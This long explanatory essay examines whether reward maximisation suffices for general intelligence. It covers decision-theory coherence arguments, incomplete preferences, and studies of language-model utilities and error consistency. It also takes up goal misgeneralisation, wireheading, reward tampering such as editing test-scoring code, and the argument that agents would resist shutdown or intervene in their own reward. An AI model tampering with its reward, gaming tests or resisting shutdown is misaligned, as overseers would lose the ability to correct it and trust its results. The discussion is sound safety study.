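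| Way of working | Speed | Care with crockery |
|---|---|---|
| Rushed | 10 | 0 |
| Very cautious | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |

If speed has weight $w$ and care has weight $1-w$, the rushed way scores $10w$, the cautious way scores $10(1-w)$, and the balanced way always scores 4. At least one of the other two always scores 5 or more, so the robot never chooses the balanced way, even if the household would like it best.

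This is a problem for weighted sums, but not for single numbers in general. If the score were the lower of the two figures, the balanced way would get 4 and the others 0. Vamplew and colleagues make a better argument about changing preferences. If the household later decides that speed matters more, a robot that has learned about speed and care separately can switch to a different policy, while one that has learned from a fixed combination may have to learn again. They grant that an agent with one reward might develop several internal rewards, but think it more practical to design them in. They have probably shown that separate rewards are better engineering, but not that a single reward could never produce an intelligent agent.

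Glukhov's main objection is that a reward leaves out too much. Silver and colleagues imagine a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. To earn that reward, it learns to understand conversation, so that it can predict mess, and to persuade children to be tidier. Glukhov replies that the robot could instead destroy the utensils, the pets and the family to keep the kitchen clean forever. To prevent this, someone has to tell the robot beforehand what it must not do, because it can't be allowed to learn by trial and error that killing is wrong. A new toddler or parakeet in the house may require new rules. Glukhov adds that the right trade-offs between objectives probably have to come from outside the agent too.

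Most of this concerns whether we would want the robot, since a machine that could defeat a household might still be very intelligent. But the example also shows a gap in the first step, because an agent that can simplify its surroundings may no longer need some of the abilities they originally required. A robot in an empty house, for instance, doesn't need to understand children.

Glukhov also argues that an intelligent agent can set goals for itself, such as getting from Palo Alto to San Francisco by five o'clock, and that maximising reward does not capture this. Silver and colleagues would treat such a goal as a subgoal, adopted because reaching San Francisco leads to reward later. That account works for business trips, but it is hard to say what the reward is for a lifelong commitment to a friend or an unprofitable company. If we assume there must be one, the claim that maximising reward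 is enough becomes impossible to test.

### Can a learner get there?

Other objections apply only to the conjecture about learning, not to the claim about maximisers. In the TechTalks essay, Roitblat points out that AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, a way to search through moves, and a network that turns a board position into move probabilities. It did not have to discover that it was playing a game, that players take turns or that it couldn't throw the board on the floor. Roitblat notes that psychologists once made a similar mistake when they thought they had taught pigeons to peck a lit key for food. Pigeons will peck a lit key in a dark box without any reward.

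Silver and colleagues can accept much of this. They say that some knowledge has to be innate, since a newborn gazelle must run from a lion before it has time to learn, and that learning speed depends on what designers build in. Later research has also reduced how much designers need to build in. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, cite a program that mastered Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games by planning with a model it had learned. Even so, Roitblat's point limits what we can conclude from AlphaZero. It succeeded through reward together with a well-chosen design, so we can't tell from its success how far reward would go without that design.

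Roitblat also argues that reward can only select among actions that already exist. A mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and navigate by sonar like a bat. The mouse's body does limit what it can do, but even a small set of actions can be combined in a huge number of ways. A keyboard has only about a hundred keys, yet any computer program that a person could write can be typed on it. The difficulty is finding the good sequences, as with the lock.

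Glukhov similarly argues that no agent trained on a single reward could reinvent efficient error-correcting codes, which let computers repair damaged data. That now looks too pessimistic. Silver and Sutton describe AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Because AlphaProof started from human proofs, it is weaker evidence about learning from reward alone.

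Alexander, in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, proposes a harder test. People can design reinforcement learning agents, so a general intelligence should be able to do so too. If reward is a direct path to general intelligence, there should be some environment in which reward leads an agent to design good agents. Alexander describes one:

1. The environment picks a number at random and asks the agent to use exactly that many keystrokes to write a new agent, with a proof that the program will always produce an action.
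2. It measures how good the new agent is.
3. It gives the result to the first agent as a reward, and then starts again.

The fixed number of keystrokes is meant to stop the agent from repeatedly producing easy designs. If a poor design took 10 keystrokes and earned a reward of 1, while a better one took 100 and earned 2, the agent would do best by typing the poor one repeatedly. The proof is needed because a program stuck in a loop could stall the environment forever.

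The hard part of this test is measuring intelligence. Alexander suggests using Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence or a computable approximation to it, and complains that Silver and colleagues never define what makes a learner "sufficiently powerful". The test uses somebody's external criterion of intelligence as the reward signal. A pebble collector might also learn to design agents to help it find pebbles. Alexander replies that we couldn't be sure of this in advance, because a clever agent might collect pebbles without designing anything.

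Alexander takes no position on whether computers will be able to design such agents, and their failure to do so would not refute the claim about perfect maximisers. Alexander also doubts that evolution works by reward, whereas Silver and colleagues treat reproductive success as one possible reward behind natural intelligence.

### Rewards grounded in the world

Silver and Sutton carried the idea further in their 2025 essay, arguing that AI has relied too heavily on human data and that agents should learn mostly from their own experience over months or years. They also want to change where rewards come from. Developers often train language models on people's judgements of an answer, made before anyone has seen its results. Silver and Sutton call this "prejudgement" and think it limits an agent to strategies its judges can already appreciate.

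They propose "grounded" rewards instead, which measure what happens in the world. A person can provide a grounded reward if they are reacting to consequences. For example, someone who eats a cake and reports how it tasted is doing this, while an expert who rates the recipe by reading it is prejudging. Other grounded rewards include exam results, heart rate, profit and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air.

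Silver and Sutton repeat that a single reward may be enough for broad intelligence, but acknowledge that maximising one doesn't look like a good way to get an assistant that people can steer. To solve this, they propose a neural network that calculates the reward from what the user says and what happens in the world. It might combine heart rate, sleep and step counts for a user who wants to get fitter, or use exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. The agent learns from this reward, while the user's satisfaction gradually corrects the network.

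In a footnote, Silver and Sutton describe the user's feedback as the agent's overall objective and the calculated reward as an intrinsic one that serves it. Their answer is mixed, because the system would calculate the reward that trains it from moment to moment, but a person outside it would decide whether that reward was right. They hope that users would notice and correct a bad reward before it did much damage, though they say this is not guaranteed. An agent might also learn to keep users satisfied without serving them well, for example by making an unhealthy habit look harmless.

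The essay reports no new experiments. On the learning conjecture, Silver and Sutton concede that agents like AlphaZero did not move from simulated problems with precise rewards to the open-ended problems of the real world. They expect this to change soon because agents can now use computers and act over long periods. AlphaProof supports this forecast only for mathematics, where a proof checker can verify the answer.

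### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left Google DeepMind to test the idea with a new company, Ineffable Intelligence. It was formed in London in November 2025, and Silver became a director in January (Fortune, 2026). In April it raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*). Sutton started a separate laboratory in July to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

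Ineffable's aims are close to the strongest form of the learning conjecture. Writing for Sequoia, one of Ineffable's investors, Huang and Lin say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company is building a "superlearner" that will discover all knowledge from its own experience, starting with basic movement. It would do this without imitating people or first training on existing data. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investor, similarly describes agents that discover new knowledge for themselves.

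These are investors' descriptions of a plan. In June, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company had "grand ambitions and no product". Between April and September, Stanciuc and Kahn reported funding, a deal for computing power and six senior hires, but no experimental results. The company's existence shows that Silver and the investors take the conjecture seriously, but it isn't evidence that the conjecture is true.

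The plan would remove human examples but leave other outside influences. Kahn describes reinforcement learning as maximising a reward set by the person training the model. Huang and Lin write that the superlearner will live in "a world built to teach it". Someone has to design that world, and if Silver and colleagues are right about rich environments, its design will largely determine which abilities the agent needs to learn.

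## Must a capable agent act as a maximiser?

Silver and colleagues' argument is about agents that maximise a reward. An older argument from economics and decision theory seems to show that any sensible agent maximises something, whatever its designers intended. If that is right, a generally intelligent system always has an objective, and we only need to ask where the objective came from.

### Four conditions on preferences

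In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's choices between gambles fit a single numerical scale. They found four conditions, or axioms, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain with an apple, a banana and some chocolate:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options. Either it prefers one of them or it is equally happy with both.
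- Transitivity: if the agent likes the apple at least as much as the banana, and the banana at least as much as the chocolate, then it likes the apple at least as much as the chocolate.
- Independence: if the agent prefers the apple to the banana, it also prefers a coin toss between apple and chocolate to the same toss between banana and chocolate, however the coin is weighted.
- Continuity: if the apple is best and the chocolate worst, some gamble between those two is exactly as good to the agent as the banana.

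An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if we can give each option a number, its utility, so that the agent prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. We can set the apple's utility at 1 and the chocolate's at 0. Suppose the agent is equally happy with a banana and with a gamble that gives a 70% chance of the apple and a 30% chance of the chocolate. Then the banana's utility is 0.7, and the agent will prefer it to a fair coin toss between the other two, which has an expected utility of 0.5. The scale is arbitrary, so utilities of 15 for the apple, 12 for the banana and 5 for the chocolate would describe the same preferences.

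The theorem describes an agent's choices and doesn't imply that the agent calculates anything. It also gives no reason why an agent should satisfy the axioms. Bowling and colleagues mention experiments by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others, who found that people often violate the axioms. Since people are our main example of general intelligence, an agent can't need to satisfy the axioms strictly to be generally intelligent. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person may have a rational goal and still pursue it badly. That is fair, but it means the theorem is about ideal goals and much less about how intelligent agents behave.

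### From utility to reward

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. Bowling and colleagues point out that this could mean any system able to achieve every such goal would have to maximise reward, at least implicitly. The hypothesis is stronger than von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem because it requires reward to arrive one step at a time, while utility can be assigned to a whole history of events.

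If an agent's preferences between histories satisfy the four axioms, we can define the reward for a step as the amount by which it changes the utility of the history so far. If the history had a utility of 5 and the next step raises it to 7, the reward is 2. But this reward may depend on the whole history, which a real agent might not be able to remember. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

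Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Utility then has the form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

where $t$ is a step, $h$ is the history that follows it, $r(t)$ is the reward for the step and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount between 0 and 1. Suppose two possible futures have utilities of 10 and 4. If the same step comes before both, with a reward of 2 and a discount of 0.9, the utilities become 11 and 5.6. The gap has shrunk from 6 to 5.4, but the better future is still better. Under this axiom, nothing that happens first can reverse the agent's preference about what comes next.

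Some ordinary goals violate this. Someone who likes variety will want salad for dinner after a pizza lunch, and pizza after a salad lunch. No fixed rewards for pizza and salad can reproduce both preferences.

### Two rooms and two buttons

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a very small example of the same problem, with two states and two actions. As an illustration, a robot walks back and forth between two rooms, each with a red button and a blue button, and presses one button on each visit. We want it to use a different colour in each room, but we don't mind which room gets which colour.

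Two of the four policies are acceptable. Suppose some reward makes both of them optimal. One presses red in room 1 and the other presses blue, so both colours are optimal there. By the same reasoning, both are optimal in room 2. But a policy that makes an optimal choice in every room is itself optimal, so pressing red everywhere and pressing blue everywhere must be optimal too.

We could try to get round this by paying 1 for red in room 1 and 1 for blue in room 2:

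| Room 1 | Room 2 | Acceptable? | Reward per round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | Yes | 2 |
| Blue | Red | Yes | 0 |
| Red | Red | No | 1 |
| Blue | Blue | No | 1 |

This makes one acceptable policy the best and the other the worst. No other choice of rewards works either. Between them, the two acceptable policies press each button in each room once, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Each pair therefore earns the same total reward, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

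*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that a set of policies is the optimal set for some Markov reward only if we can describe it by listing the permitted actions in each state and allowing every combination of them. "Always walk in the same direction" fails this test, because permitting all four directions in every square also permits changing direction. Playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability can't be the only optimal policy either, since always playing rock would earn just as much reward.

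Such cases are common, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and such sets were more common when the acceptable policies differed more. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even when no single reward works in both. A designer may therefore need to know which environment the agent will be in before choosing its reward.

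Memory solves the two-room problem. If the robot's state includes the last button it pressed, we can give it a reward of 1 whenever it presses a different colour from last time. The robot will then alternate colours as it alternates rooms, and it can start with either. Remembering the last button doubles the number of states from two to four. Other goals need longer memories, and the number of states grows quickly. With two buttons, there are about a million possible sequences of the last 20 presses, and a learner that treated each one as a separate situation would need an enormous amount of experience. Neural networks can often generalise from similar situations, which reduces the extra experience needed but doesn't eliminate it.

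Another solution is to use several reward numbers at once. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that this can pick out almost any set of deterministic policies, though Bowling and colleagues note that it means giving up at least one axiom. So the reward hypothesis is false for simple rewards and simple states, but much closer to true if the agent can remember enough. For example, an agent can maximise variety if it keeps track of what it has already done.

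### Money pumps

None of this explains why a capable agent would satisfy the axioms. A common answer is that others could exploit it if it didn't. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022), the test is whether an otherwise rational agent that knows in advance what decisions it faces would still end up paying for something it could have kept for free.

Suppose an agent owns painting A and has £100. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £1 to swap a painting for one it prefers. A dealer offers C in exchange for A and £1, and the agent accepts. The dealer then offers B for C and £1, and finally A for B and £1. The agent accepts both offers, which leaves it with A again but only £97, and after 33 such rounds it has A and £1.

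This simple pump relies on the agent judging each offer without considering later ones. If there were only the first three offers and the agent knew them in advance, it could see that accepting the second would lead to B and then back to A. It would stop at C, having paid only £1 for something it prefers to A, which isn't a loss by its own standards. Gustafsson's test rules out pumps that depend on surprising the agent, so a convincing argument needs a more carefully designed series of offers.

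Writers on AI safety have built a broader "coherence argument" on such examples. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reconstructs it roughly like this:

1. Unless an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility, it is liable to choose plans that are worse, by its own standards, than others it could have chosen.
2. A sufficiently advanced agent will not choose such plans.
3. A sufficiently advanced agent will therefore act as if it maximises expected utility.

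Many of these writers go on to conclude that advanced AI systems will have goals, seek resources and resist being switched off.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objects that any agent can be described as maximising expected utility, whatever it does. Suppose we list what an agent does after every possible history. We can then define a utility function that gives 1 whenever the agent does what is listed and 0 whenever it does anything else. The agent maximises this function.

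Shah's example is a robot that does nothing but twitch. If each twitch has a utility of 1, 100 twitches in 100 steps is the best possible result. Nobody can exploit the robot, because it doesn't want anything they could take away. Shah argues that such a robot could in principle be intelligent, since it might predict the future very accurately and never use its predictions.

The same argument applies to the owner of painting A, who might like histories that involve swapping paintings in a circle and paying for it. The money pump shows that the agent is making a mistake only if we assume that it cares about which painting and how much money it ends up with. This assumption is natural, but it doesn't follow from the axioms. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) also notes that an agent's utility can depend on its own actions and the path it took, as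 well as on the final state of the world. For example, a trading program could value both profit and keeping to the rules.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, argued against Shah in 2021 that coherence arguments still push agents towards goal-directed behaviour. Such a push probably exists in practice. If a training process scores agents on results, an agent that gives up resources only to end up where it started will score badly, and training will tend to remove the habit. But this pressure comes from the training, not the axioms. It also acts only on losses that the training measures, and it doesn't settle whether the agent comes to pursue the reward itself. Shah accepts that people are likely to build goal-directed systems, and that an agent with an explicit utility function would usually be one. He objects only to inferring goals from intelligence alone.

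### Agents that can't compare everything

Thornley attacks the first step of the coherence argument instead. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which people often cite in support of that step, does not concern exploitation. The "Dutch book" theorems do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about avoiding inferior policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

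Thornley thinks completeness is the weakest point. Suppose you have to choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and you don't prefer either. If you were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it, but many people still wouldn't have a preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with such gaps can't be an expected utility maximiser, because no pair of numbers can represent its preferences between the two options.

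A money pump can also exploit gaps in an agent's preferences. Suppose an agent has an egg and a dollar, and has no preference between an album and the egg, with or without the dollar. If someone offers the album for the egg and the dollar, the agent may accept. If they then offer just the egg for the album, it may accept again, and it has lost a dollar for nothing. In *Why Not Subagents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences lead agents into inferior plans. Wentworth had earlier argued the opposite, using the example of an agent that keeps whichever pizza it already has, anchovy or mushroom, and never trades one for the other.

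Thornley answers that the agent can follow a policy of never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, it will refuse the egg alone and keep the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it had no preference between the album and the egg alone. This holds if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can work out what it would do later. If it lacks that knowledge, it may still lose the dollar, but we could blame its ignorance rather than its preferences.

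In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) turns this into a formal choice rule. The agent compares whole plans, discards any that are worse than another, and never switches to a plan that was worse than one it had earlier. Petersen proves that if such an agent plans by reasoning backwards from the possible endings, it avoids sure losses and takes sure gains, even when it is uncertain about what will happen.

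A remaining worry is that following the rule for long enough could fill in the agent's gaps, so that it ends up behaving like an ordinary maximiser. This matters to Petersen because Thornley had proposed using gaps to build AI systems that don't resist being switched off. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't choose between hay and water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. Petersen also proves that, for an agent unaware of its future choices, the rule fills in no gaps if no new options appear, and that there is a permanent limit on how many it fills if they do. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the rule merely moves all the filling-in to the moment when the agent picks its plan. That may be a serious problem for the shutdown proposal, but it doesn't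 affect the result about exploitation, since the agent loses nothing by picking either plan.

Thornley and Petersen seem right that an agent can avoid sure losses without being a maximiser, but it needs memory, much like the robot with two buttons. An agent that looks only at the options in front of it could not know that it had just given up the egg and a dollar. A weaker form of the coherence argument survives. If an agent cares about outcomes, can compare all of them and satisfies the other axioms, it acts as an expected utility maximiser. And if it keeps losing things that its training rewards, training will probably make it more consistent. How consistent trained systems are is an empirical question.

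### Do language models have consistent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models with 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two events at a time, asked which it preferred, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question again with the order reversed and combined the answers.

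They then fitted a utility to each event, allowing for some randomness. Each event $x$ has an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$, and the probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ is

$$p_{xy} = \Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

where Φ converts a distance into a probability using the normal curve. If two events have average utilities of 2 and 1 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should prefer the first about 84% of the time.

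Larger models fitted this description better. To test for transitivity, Mazeika and colleagues checked whether a model's preferences among three events formed a cycle, like the one that ruined the owner of painting A. Random choices would form a cycle in a quarter of these sets of three, but the largest models' choices did so in fewer than 1%. The utilities that larger models gave to gambles were also closer to the average utility of the possible results, as expected utility theory requires.

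The researchers also tested in two ways whether the preferences were more than a list of answers. The first test used 20 small scenarios in which one starting situation was more likely than another to lead to a good outcome. Larger models valued the situations more consistently with the outcomes they led to, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. The second test used open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. More than 60% of the time, the largest models named the option they had given the highest utility.

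These results are fairly strong evidence that large models rank outcomes consistently when asked, but weaker evidence that their preferences are complete. A model that must answer "A" or "B" has no way to express a preferential gap, and Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness mainly by how decisively the models answered. A better test would be Thornley's, which involves adding something small to one option and seeing whether the answer changes. Most of the experiments also recorded what models said they would choose, rather than what they chose when acting.

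It is also unclear where the preferences come from. Larger models had similar utilities, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much the same text. Almost certainly, nobody intended some of the preferences. For instance, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A system can evidently acquire consistent preferences during training without anyone choosing them.

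### Do language models fail consistently?

A maximiser with the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested for this by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and dividing their errors into two parts. Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from attempt to attempt:

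$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

For coding tasks, the researchers recorded which automatic tests the model's program passed. Imagine two models attempting a task with two tests:

| Model | Passes test 1 | Passes test 2 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Always | Never | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
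| Erratic | Half the time | Half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The two models fail equally often, but all of the steady model's error is systematic, while half of the erratic model's is random. A model with a high share of random error isn't necessarily bad. One that passes each test nine times out of ten has an error of only 0.1, but 90% of that error is random.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. On every type of task, failures were more erratic when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared the longer half of the attempts at each science question and each software repair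 with the shorter half. The longer attempts were still clearly more erratic, even though their success rate was similar.

The effect of model size was mixed. On easy general-knowledge questions, error-incoherence was lower in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones. On the hardest questions, it stayed about the same or rose with size, although this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a program that moves towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks had lower bias and variance, but bias fell much faster. They interpret this to mean that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

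Combining several attempts reduces the randomness. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while the bias stayed the same. In the table above, averaging five attempts would cut the erratic model's variance from 0.25 to 0.05 and its error-incoherence from 50% to about 17%. An agent acting in the world can't always combine attempts, because it may not be able to undo its first one.

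Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is likely to fail inconsistently on complex tasks, and that these failures are unlikely to come from pursuing a stable goal. Their measurements support the claim about inconsistency better than the claim about goals. A chess player who always wants to win may lose in a different way each time, and their measure would count those losses mostly as variance. The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believe that the training objectives matched the tasks reasonably well. They acknowledge that if developers trained a model on a badly chosen objective, bias could come to dominate as the model became more capable. Their results are therefore little evidence of how a model would behave if its training had taught it the wrong goal.

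### Steady preferences and erratic actions

*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* measured different things, though their findings seem to disagree. Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked models for one-word answers and combined many of them, which averages out much of the randomness in the answers. Hägele and colleagues measured that randomness directly, in tasks where one mistake can affect everything that follows.

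A model could have very consistent preferences and still fail erratically on long tasks. Suppose it does what serves its goal best on 99% of steps and slips at random on the rest. Its chance of finishing without a slip is about 90% over 10 steps, 37% over 100 and less than 1% over 500. A model that notices and corrects its slips would do much better, so this kind of incoherence may shrink as models get better at checking their work.

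A capable system can therefore pursue a goal steadily enough for us to predict what it will try to do, even if it can't compare every pair of outcomes and doesn't act perfectly on its preferences. The axioms don't determine whether the goal has to come from outside, because they take an agent's preferences as given. Bowling and colleagues prove one version of their theorem for an agent's own goals, with a reward the agent can calculate from its observations, and extend it to a designer's goals under the same conditions on the preferences.

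## What reward does to a learner, and whether the learner comes to pursue it

The axioms of decision theory take an agent's preferences as given, but a machine that learns from reward gets its preferences from training. Many people assume that such a machine will end up wanting reward. We can see whether it must by working out how a single reward changes the machine, which takes only a little algebra for the simplest learning rule.

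### One rewarded choice

Imagine a machine with a red button and a blue button. Its policy has a single parameter, θ, which sets the probability $p$ of pressing red:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta}}$$

At θ = 0, the machine presses each button half the time. Training should raise the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, r(a)$, where $r(a)$ is the reward for button $a$. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so

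$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_a r(a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, r(a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

The last expression is an average over the presses that the machine makes. The learning algorithm therefore doesn't need to know in advance what each button pays. It can wait for a press, observe the reward $r$, and update θ:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

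This rule is REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method. For our machine, the slope of the logarithm is $1-p$ for red and $-p$ for blue. Suppose the step size η is 1, and the machine presses red and earns a reward of 1. Then θ rises by 1 × 1 × 0.5, from 0 to 0.5, and the probability of pressing red rises to 0.62. A second rewarded press of red would raise it to 0.71.

Now suppose someone disconnects the reward after the first press, so that every later press earns 0. Each update multiplies the slope by zero, so θ stays at 0.5 and the machine keeps pressing red 62% of the time. The reward changed the policy but was never an input to it, since the formula for $p$ contains only θ. The machine therefore can't detect that the reward has stopped or try to get it back.

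The size of a reward also doesn't tell the machine how good an action was compared with the alternatives. If both buttons pay 5, then whichever one the machine presses first jumps from 50% to 92%. These jumps cancel out on average, but any single machine may acquire a strong habit for no good reason. Most algorithms reduce this problem by comparing the reward with a prediction. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, does this one step at a time:

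$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

$V$ is the learner's current estimate of a state's value. Suppose the can-collecting robot values a corridor at 2, moves into a room that it values at 4, and gets no reward on the way. With a discount rate of 0.9, the TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6, so the move turned out better than expected. The learner raises its estimate for the corridor by a fraction of the error, and can also use the error in place of $r$ to make the same move more likely next time. Through repeated updates like this, a reward gradually affects choices made long before it arrives.

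Predictions also change what happens when rewards stop. If the button machine predicts a reward of 0.62 and receives none, the error is −0.62, and the probability of pressing red falls from 0.62 to 0.57. The habit fades only while the algorithm keeps updating θ, so if training has ended, the probability stays the same.

### Turner's argument

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues from this mechanism that trained agents generally will not pursue reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without the reward. Such an agent would, for example, rather have the brain's response to pizza than eat the pizza.

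Suppose a person trains a cleaning robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. When the reward arrives, the robot's network is presumably processing the rubbish and the bin, so the reward strengthens routines such as "if there is rubbish ahead, pick it up". Later, the robot becomes clever enough to understand what the button does. Turner asks why it would want to press the button, since its decisions come from routines about rubbish. The robot can also predict that pressing the button would make it press the button more often, and that a robot devoted to the button would leave rubbish on the floor. That would be a bad outcome by the robot's existing standards.

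Turner argues that although training selects agents that get a lot of reward, it need not select agents that want reward, because it selects just as strongly for wanting anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets a reward exactly when rubbish reaches the bin, an agent that wants rubbish in bins scores as well as one that wants reward. Evolution similarly selected for reproductive success without producing animals that pursue it as such. A critic might answer that an agent early in training could think "putting this away will earn reward", and that training would strengthen the thought. Turner replies that an agent in a blue room could equally think "putting this away will lead to a blue wall", and nobody expects that agent to end up pursuing blue walls.

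Certain learning algorithms have also been proven to find the policy that earns the most reward. Turner objects that these proofs assume far more exploration than any real agent does. With that much exploration, if an addictive drug on the other side of the world gave enough reward, the algorithm would eventually send the agent to fetch it. A real agent would soon die if it tried everything once, so it may never try the drug or press a button that delivers reward.

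The account of what a reward does is secure because it follows from the update rule, but the account of what the agent comes to want is much less secure. It assumes that the agent is thinking about the task, not the reward, when the reward arrives, which depends on the agent. Turner accepts that reward would strengthen thoughts about reward if the agent already had them, and that many different tasks might all strengthen those thoughts while each task-specific routine gets only a little training. Turner still expects desires for reward to be weaker and secondary, but notes that some people seem to have strong ones. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, and Turner had not tried to analyse training that starts from a language model.

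### A coin at the end of the level

A well-known example of Turner's point about what accompanies reward comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin, as Højmark and colleagues recount.

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that only happened to earn reward in the old one. An agent that jumps over every obstacle on its way to the wrong place is clearly competent, though its failure can look like a lack of ability. The problem also occurs outside learning from reward. Højmark and colleagues mention an image classifier for pneumonia that learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

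In CoinRun, the agent's designers set its reward externally. Its goal of running right came from the way the levels were laid out, and neither the reward rule nor the designers' intentions specified it. An agent trained on an externally set reward therefore does not necessarily pursue an externally set goal. Adding levels with the coin elsewhere could teach the agent to distinguish reaching the coin from running right, but someone has to think of that difference first, and a large system may have many such differences.

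CoinRun supports Turner in that the agent pursued something correlated with reward. But it is a weak test of whether agents come to pursue reward itself. The agent had no information about how the game computed its score and no way to interfere with that computation, so we wouldn't expect it to form a goal about the score or how it was computed.

### Ideal agents that take the shortcut

Some theorists have argued the opposite for agents that understand where their reward comes from. Acting directly on one's reward signal is called wireheading, after experiments in which animals worked for electrical stimulation of the brain. Reward tampering is a broader term that includes changing the process that computes the reward, for example by editing the code that scores a test.

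Ring and Orseau gave ideal agents similar to AIXI a "delusion box", which lets an agent alter its own observations in any way it chooses. A reward-maximiser sets the box to show the maximum reward at every step. An agent that seeks a fixed goal does much the same if it recognises the goal by its observations, setting the box to show the goal as already achieved. The knowledge-seeking agent has no such reason to use the box, because it would learn nothing new about the world from faked observations.

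The argument assumes that the agent already maximises something defined by its inputs, has unlimited computing power for planning, and can reach a working box. Given these assumptions, the result is hardly surprising, because the agent's objective depends on the inputs it receives and not on how they were produced.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, try to reach a similar conclusion without an ideal agent. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1, truthfully showing how well things are going in the world. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent's past experience fits two hypotheses equally well: the reward is the number on the box, or it is the number the camera sees. The agent can find out which is true by holding a paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera.

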